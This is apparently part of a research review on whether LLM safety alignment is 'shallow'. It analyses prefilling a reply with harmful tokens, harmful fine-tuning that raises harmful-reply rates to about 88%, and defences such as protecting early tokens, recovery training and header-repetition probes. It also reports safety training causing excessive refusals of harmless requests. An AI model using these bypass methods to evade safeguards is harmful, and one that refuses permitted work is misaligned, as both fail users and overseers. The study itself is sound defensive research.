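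A direct test would record the gradient at every position during the original safety training, then compare early and late tokens to which the base model gave the same probability. If the early tokens still had larger gradients, position would matter independently of probability. A second test could use refusals with unusual wording near the end, chosen so that it doesn't affect how harmful the reply is. Supervised fine-tuning should teach the model that wording because the loss scores every token, while reinforcement learning with a reward based only on harm mostly should not. The two methods may well produce early peaks for different reasons.

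To test whether the template is useful because its tokens are fixed, researchers could train two copies of a base model on the same conversations, one with fixed template tokens and one with tokens that change between conversations. If the explanation is right, patching the tokens between request and reply should have a much smaller effect in the second copy.

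## Does the pattern show that safety alignment is shallow?

Qi and colleagues take the early peak in divergence as evidence that safety training hardly reaches past the opening of a reply. Their argument has four steps:

1. The base and chat models' predictions differ mainly at the first response tokens.
2. The chat model's predictions for later tokens are therefore close to the base model's.
3. Whether a reply is safe therefore depends on how it begins.
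4. Safety alignment is therefore shallow.

They call alignment shallow if training changed the model's predictions mainly over the first few output tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. They call it deep if the model can recover from a harmful beginning. The first definition concerns where the predictions changed and the second concerns how the model behaves, so they aren't opposites. A model's predictions could differ from its base model's throughout a harmful answer without the model ever stopping. The argument therefore needs evidence about the model's behaviour as well as where its predictions changed.

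### Small differences late in a reply

The early peak is real, although the chain rule accounts for part of it. The inference about later predictions is weaker, because "close" describes the average difference at a single token, and small differences can add up over hundreds of tokens.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a chat model is 20 tokens into a harmful answer. At each further token it has a 1% chance of breaking off to refuse, while the base model has a 0.01% chance. If the models agree on everything else, the divergence at each token is

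$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.0001}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.9999}\approx 0.036\text{ nats}.$$

That would be almost invisible on a curve that starts near 2 nats. Yet over the next 200 tokens, the chat model would have about an 87% chance ($1-0.99^{200}$) of breaking off, compared with 2% for the base model. So a low, flat curve is compatible with a model that nearly always recovers.

The chat models that researchers have tested recover much less often than this, and their safety generally weakens when a reply doesn't open with a refusal. But some protection seems to remain after the opening. When Qi and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, 57.0% of its finished replies were harmful, hardly more than after 20 tokens. The base model wrote harmful replies 68.6% of the time without being given a harmful opening. If the chat model's predictions after the opening matched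 the base model's, its rate should have been at least that high. The comparison is rough, because the two tests started from different text and only the worst replies counted as harmful.

### Divergence as a measure of safety

Divergence from the base model is also a doubtful measure of safety. Given the opening of a refusal, base models already continue most refusals as refusals, so a safe model need not differ from its base model after that opening.

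Divergence also doesn't show whether a change made a model more or less safe. The divergence curve that Qi and colleagues measured after harmful fine-tuning also peaked over the first tokens, although six updates of that training raised the rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%. Training a model to refuse can therefore produce a curve of the same shape as training it to stop refusing.

If a base model is already fairly safe after pretraining, as in *Beyond Safe Data*, a chat model built on it could be safe throughout its replies, yet its safety alignment could still look shallow on the KL curve.

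A more direct measure is the recovery rate. For a harmful request $x$ and the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, it is

$$R(k)=\Pr\big[\text{the finished reply is safe}\mid x,\,h_{\le k}\big].$$

This requires no base model. It also distinguishes a model that turns back from one that just words its harmful answers differently.

### How much depends on the opening

The claim that a reply's safety depends on its beginning has better support, because several experiments, including the prefilling test on base models, changed the opening and measured the result. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) set only one token in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*.

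They first collected a chat model's refusals and counted the opening tokens. For 50 harmful requests, every refusal from Llama 2 7B Chat began with "I". Their defence picks the first token of every reply from these opening tokens, whatever the request, and lets the model write the rest. They report that this greatly reduces harmful output under a range of attacks, while harmless requests still get useful answers.

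But a reply that starts with "I" can continue as "I cannot" or "I can help". If the method works on both harmful and harmless requests, which continuation the model produces must still depend on the request in its context, at the second token or later. So the fixed token, which doesn't determine the refusal by itself, seems to return the reply to a start from which the model's own training can produce one.

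Qi and colleagues tested the importance of the opening in another way, by protecting it during fine-tuning. Their objective limits how far the new model can move from the original chat model at each position. Its gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by a weight, which simplifies to

$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+\rho_t^{\,\beta_t}},\qquad \rho_t=\frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{P_{\text{chat}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

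At the start of fine-tuning the two models are the same, so $\rho_t=1$ and every weight is 1. As the probability of a training token rises, its weight falls, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it fall faster. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for tokens 2 to 5, and 0.1 for the rest. When a token is ten times as probable as in the original model, its weight is about 0.48 at position 1, 0.02 at positions 2 to 5, and 0.89 at later positions. The objective therefore limits how much fine-tuning changes the first five predictions and barely restricts the rest.

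The table gives the percentage of harmful replies before and after fine-tuning on different data.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | First five tokens protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 100 harmful examples | 1.5 | 88.9 | 4.6 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | examples of absolute obedience | 0 | 79.5 | 8.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | summaries of conversations | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 |
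| Gemma 1.1 7B, chat version | 100 harmful examples | 1.8 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, chat version | examples of absolute obedience | 0 | 83.6 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, chat version | summaries of conversations | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The models still learned useful tasks. Llama scored 50.1 on summaries with the protection and 51.7 without it. The protection lowered Llama's score more on school mathematics, from 41.7% correct to 37.4%, but did not lower Gemma's.

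This is strong evidence that the opening determines whether a reply is harmful when the model writes the reply from the start. It doesn't show that the later predictions are unsafe, since a model that opens with a refusal rarely reaches a harmful continuation. The method may also protect more than the opening. Early tokens have the largest gradients when a chat model is trained on harmful answers, so reducing their weight also shrinks the total change to the model.

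The other intervention by Qi and colleagues weakened the dependence on the opening. This was the recovery training of Llama 2 7B Chat, with replies that switch from a harmful answer to a refusal, which also raised the later part of the KL curve. With $r$ for the refusal, and $x'$ and $y'$ for a harmless request and the original model's reply to it, the training minimises

$$0.2\;\mathbb E\big[-\ln P_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+0.8\;\mathbb E\big[-\ln P_\theta(y'\mid x')\big].$$

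The model learns to predict the refusal but not the harmful text before it. The harmless pairs are there to keep its other behaviour unchanged.

| Test on harmful requests | Harmful replies, original model | Harmful replies, after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| reply starts with 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| with 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| with 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| with 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
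| optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training barely reduced the model's general usefulness. Against an older OpenAI model in a standard comparison, the trained model won 49.5% of the time and the original model won 51.8%.

A model can therefore learn to recover from a bad beginning, and the training needed only 256 harmful requests. The dependence on the opening comes from how developers trained these models, not from an unavoidable property of models that write one token at a time. The last two rows are harder to interpret because half of the safety examples were ordinary refusals, so some of the improvement there may come from extra practice in refusing at the start.

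### Three meanings of "shallow"

The final step of the argument, from dependence on the opening to shallow alignment, treats "shallow" as a single property. Researchers use the word in at least three senses:

- In output position, alignment is shallow if training changed the model's predictions mainly at the start of a reply.
- In internal representation, it is shallow if the model produces refusals without representing whether a request is harmful.
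- In robustness, it is shallow if a small change to the text or the weights is enough to remove the safe behaviour.

Where safety behaviour appears in a reply does not always indicate how robust it is. Protecting the first five tokens leaves the behaviour at the opening but makes it much harder to remove by fine-tuning. Recovery training moves safety later into the reply, but the new behaviour can be fragile.

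*Any-Depth Alignment* tested a version of Gemma 2 9B with this kind of training. When a reply began with 100 tokens of a harmful answer, the model refused to continue about 90% of the time. After 50 fine-tuning updates on a standard set of harmless instructions, it refused about 10% of the time. Qi and colleagues had found that their recovery-trained Llama 2 model kept its safety better than the original during fine-tuning on harmless data. The two results may be compatible, because a model can lose its ability to recover deep in a reply while still refusing at the start.

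Extending safety training deeper into the reply also doesn't guarantee protection against other attacks. The recovery-trained Gemma model failed 94% of the time against one method that automatically rewrites requests, and the original failed 92% of the time. Recovery training teaches a model what to do after a reply begins harmfully, which doesn't necessarily help it identify a harmful request in a new form.

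### Information about harm that outlasts refusal

Activations give evidence against the claim that alignment is shallow in a model's internal representations. Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness signal at the end of the request. When they trained models to accept harmful requests, the models stopped refusing, but the signal hardly changed.

They averaged their harmfulness score over all layers and flagged a request if the average was positive. This detector uses activations that the model computes anyway, so it can work even when the model no longer refuses.

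The detector also shows the limits of this information. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the researchers tested it on harmful requests that the models had wrongly accepted. It flagged 93.9% of them in Llama 2 7B, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 8B and 54.6% in Qwen2 7B. Some failures to refuse therefore happen despite a clear harmfulness signal, but in the last two models, more than 40% came with activations that looked harmless.

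Zhao and colleagues report that the models' refusal representation also scored much the same after harmful fine-tuning, although the models had stopped refusing. A stable score therefore doesn't guarantee stable behaviour, even though the score had tracked refusals in the original models. Fine-tuning may have broken the link between the representation and the refusal it normally leads to, which would fit Zhong and Li's finding that later layers can block a refusal. Or the score may be insensitive to the changes that fine-tuning makes.

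The information also remains available while the model writes. Leong and colleagues found that harmfulness probes taken from the template positions also work on the reply, and used them to detect harmful output during generation. When they steered the activations to counter the harmful output, attacks succeeded much less often. So the safety mechanism can be detached from the template and applied later in the reply.

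One reading of these results still supports the shallow-alignment argument. Much of the information about harm may come from pretraining, since Arditi and colleagues found that base models' activations already separate harmful from harmless requests. If so, harmful fine-tuning leaves that information intact because safety training didn't put it there. Safety training would mainly have connected it to a refusal at the start of the reply, and that connection could be easy to break. A model can thus have a durable representation of harm while its alignment, meaning what safety training added, is shallow.

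Tracking the harmfulness and refusal signals through each stage of training, starting from the base model, would help decide between these readings. Zhao and colleagues suggest such a study as future work.

### Repeating the assistant header in mid-reply

*Any-Depth Alignment*, from ByteDance and three American universities, turns the information at the template tokens into a defence. The method has a version that needs no training:

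1. At regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the program makes a temporary copy of the reply so far.
2. It adds the template's assistant header to the end of the copy.
3. The model continues the copy for up to 20 tokens.
4. If this continuation contains a refusal, the program stops the reply and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original reply continues.

The other version skips the trial continuation. It passes the header through the model once and applies a linear probe to the activations at the header. The researchers trained the probe on activations from every 25th token of 30,000 conversations, a third of them harmful.

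In the main test, each reply began with 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B refused to continue or the probe stopped its reply, with and without these additions. AdvBench is another set of harmful requests.

| Version | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary chat model | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| after recovery training | 58.1% | 47.0% |
| ordinary chat model, header repeated | 90.8% | 79.2% |
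| ordinary chat model, probe at the repeated header | 100.0% | 99.7% |

For the first two rows, the researchers looked for a refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens, so a model that refused later would count as a failure. Even so, the difference is large. An ordinary chat model with a repeated header did better than one specially trained to recover. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of a harmful answer. With the header repeated, it refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 tokens.

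These results support the claim about output position. A second header marks the start of a new turn, so the model next predicts a first response token again, and safety training had most of its effect at that position. The method gives the model another chance to start a reply, now with the harmful text in its context, but doesn't make predictions later in a reply any safer.

These results count against the claim about representation, because the harmful text had not erased the information needed for a refusal. Activations at the header overlapped for harmful and harmless conversations directly after the request, then separated as the reply got longer. A likely reason is that a disguised request may look harmless while the answer to it does not.

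The signal also depended on which token was inserted. The word "assistant" gave one of the clearest signals and a line break gave a much weaker one, so a pause in the text isn't enough by itself.

The probe's results call for more caution than those from repeating the header. The probe was trained on many labelled examples, and a probe can find information that the model itself doesn't use. In a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, repeating the header worked less well while the probe still caught nearly every case, so the information was there but the model often didn't act on it. A probe on a base model's activations at the same header might do as well, in which case its success would be little evidence about safety training.

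The probe was also hard to disable by fine-tuning. After 1,000 updates on harmless data, it still caught more than 99% of replies that began with 100 tokens of a harmful answer. After fine-tuning on harmful data, it caught about 90% in Gemma 2 and nearly all in Llama 2. So a probe can still detect harmful replies from a model's activations even when fine-tuning easily changes what the model writes.

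### When the reply begins with reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, whether it refuses is not necessarily settled in the first tokens of either its reasoning or its final answer. Reasoning tends to open with a stock phrase that has little to do with safety. If developers applied Qi and colleagues' five-token protection to such a model, they might protect that phrase but leave the decision about refusing open to change.

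Measuring divergence at the start of the final answer has a different problem, because both models receive the same reasoning as context. If that reasoning ends with the conclusion that the request is harmful, both models will probably refuse and the divergence will be low, even though safety training may have changed nearly all of the reasoning that led there. Low divergence at that point would suggest that the reasoning determines the answer, not that the alignment is shallow.

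*SAVeR²*, the November 2026 method whose divergence stays high throughout the response, gives separate rewards for an explicit assessment of the risk, the absence of harmful content, agreement between the reasoning and the answer, and useful advice alongside the refusal. We would expect high divergence if the model has learned to write a long assessment it didn't write before, so the curve alone doesn't show that the model would recover from a bad start.

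The comparison with ordinary GRPO is more informative. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got these scores on a benchmark that grades the reasoning and the final answer separately.

| Training | Safety of the reasoning | Safety of the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| none beyond the starting model | 24.6 | 71.8 |
| GRPO with a single reward for a safe response | 27.3 | 98.8 |
| the four separate rewards of *SAVeR²* | 77.9 | 98.9 |

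With a single reward, the model learned to give safe final answers while its reasoning hardly improved. This kind of shallowness is unrelated to early tokens, because the final answer comes after the reasoning. The two trained models would look equally safe if judged only on their final answers.

The broader safety also led to more refusals of harmless requests. In a test of excessive caution, the 7-billion-parameter model at first refused 42% of them, compared with 3% for the starting model. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 10%.

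*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) builds on the idea that a short stretch of text controls the rest, and tries to use this by adding a line of assessment and a decision line before each reply. In one version, the reinforcement learning reward depends on whether the decision matches the known nature of the conversation. A program can check this by comparing two words, so no second model is needed as a judge.

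Across five sets of harmful multi-turn conversations, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Asking for the two extra lines without training gave only 66.3% for Llama and 71.8% for Qwen. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

The KL curve in this paper is weaker evidence than it appears. The models it compares all start from the same instruction-tuned weights, so it doesn't measure the change from a base model to a chat model. The divergence also peaks near the position where the decision usually falls in the models' own output, but the researchers measured it on replies from the original model, which contain no assessment or decision line.

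The interventions are more convincing. The researchers replaced the model's assessment with a standard one that ended in a decision to refuse or comply, then let the model write the reply. When the decision was to refuse, even the untrained models were safe in every case. When it was to comply, the untrained models mostly became unsafe, while the trained ones remained far safer. The decision line therefore strongly affects the reply, but training had also changed the predictions after it.

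In a last test of how far that protection extends, the researchers forced a decision to refuse and then inserted the beginning of a harmful reply. In the untrained models, a few of these inserted tokens removed most of the safety that the decision had provided. The trained Llama model lost its protection gradually as the inserted text got longer. The trained Qwen model did only slightly better than the untrained one, and the difference disappeared with longer insertions.
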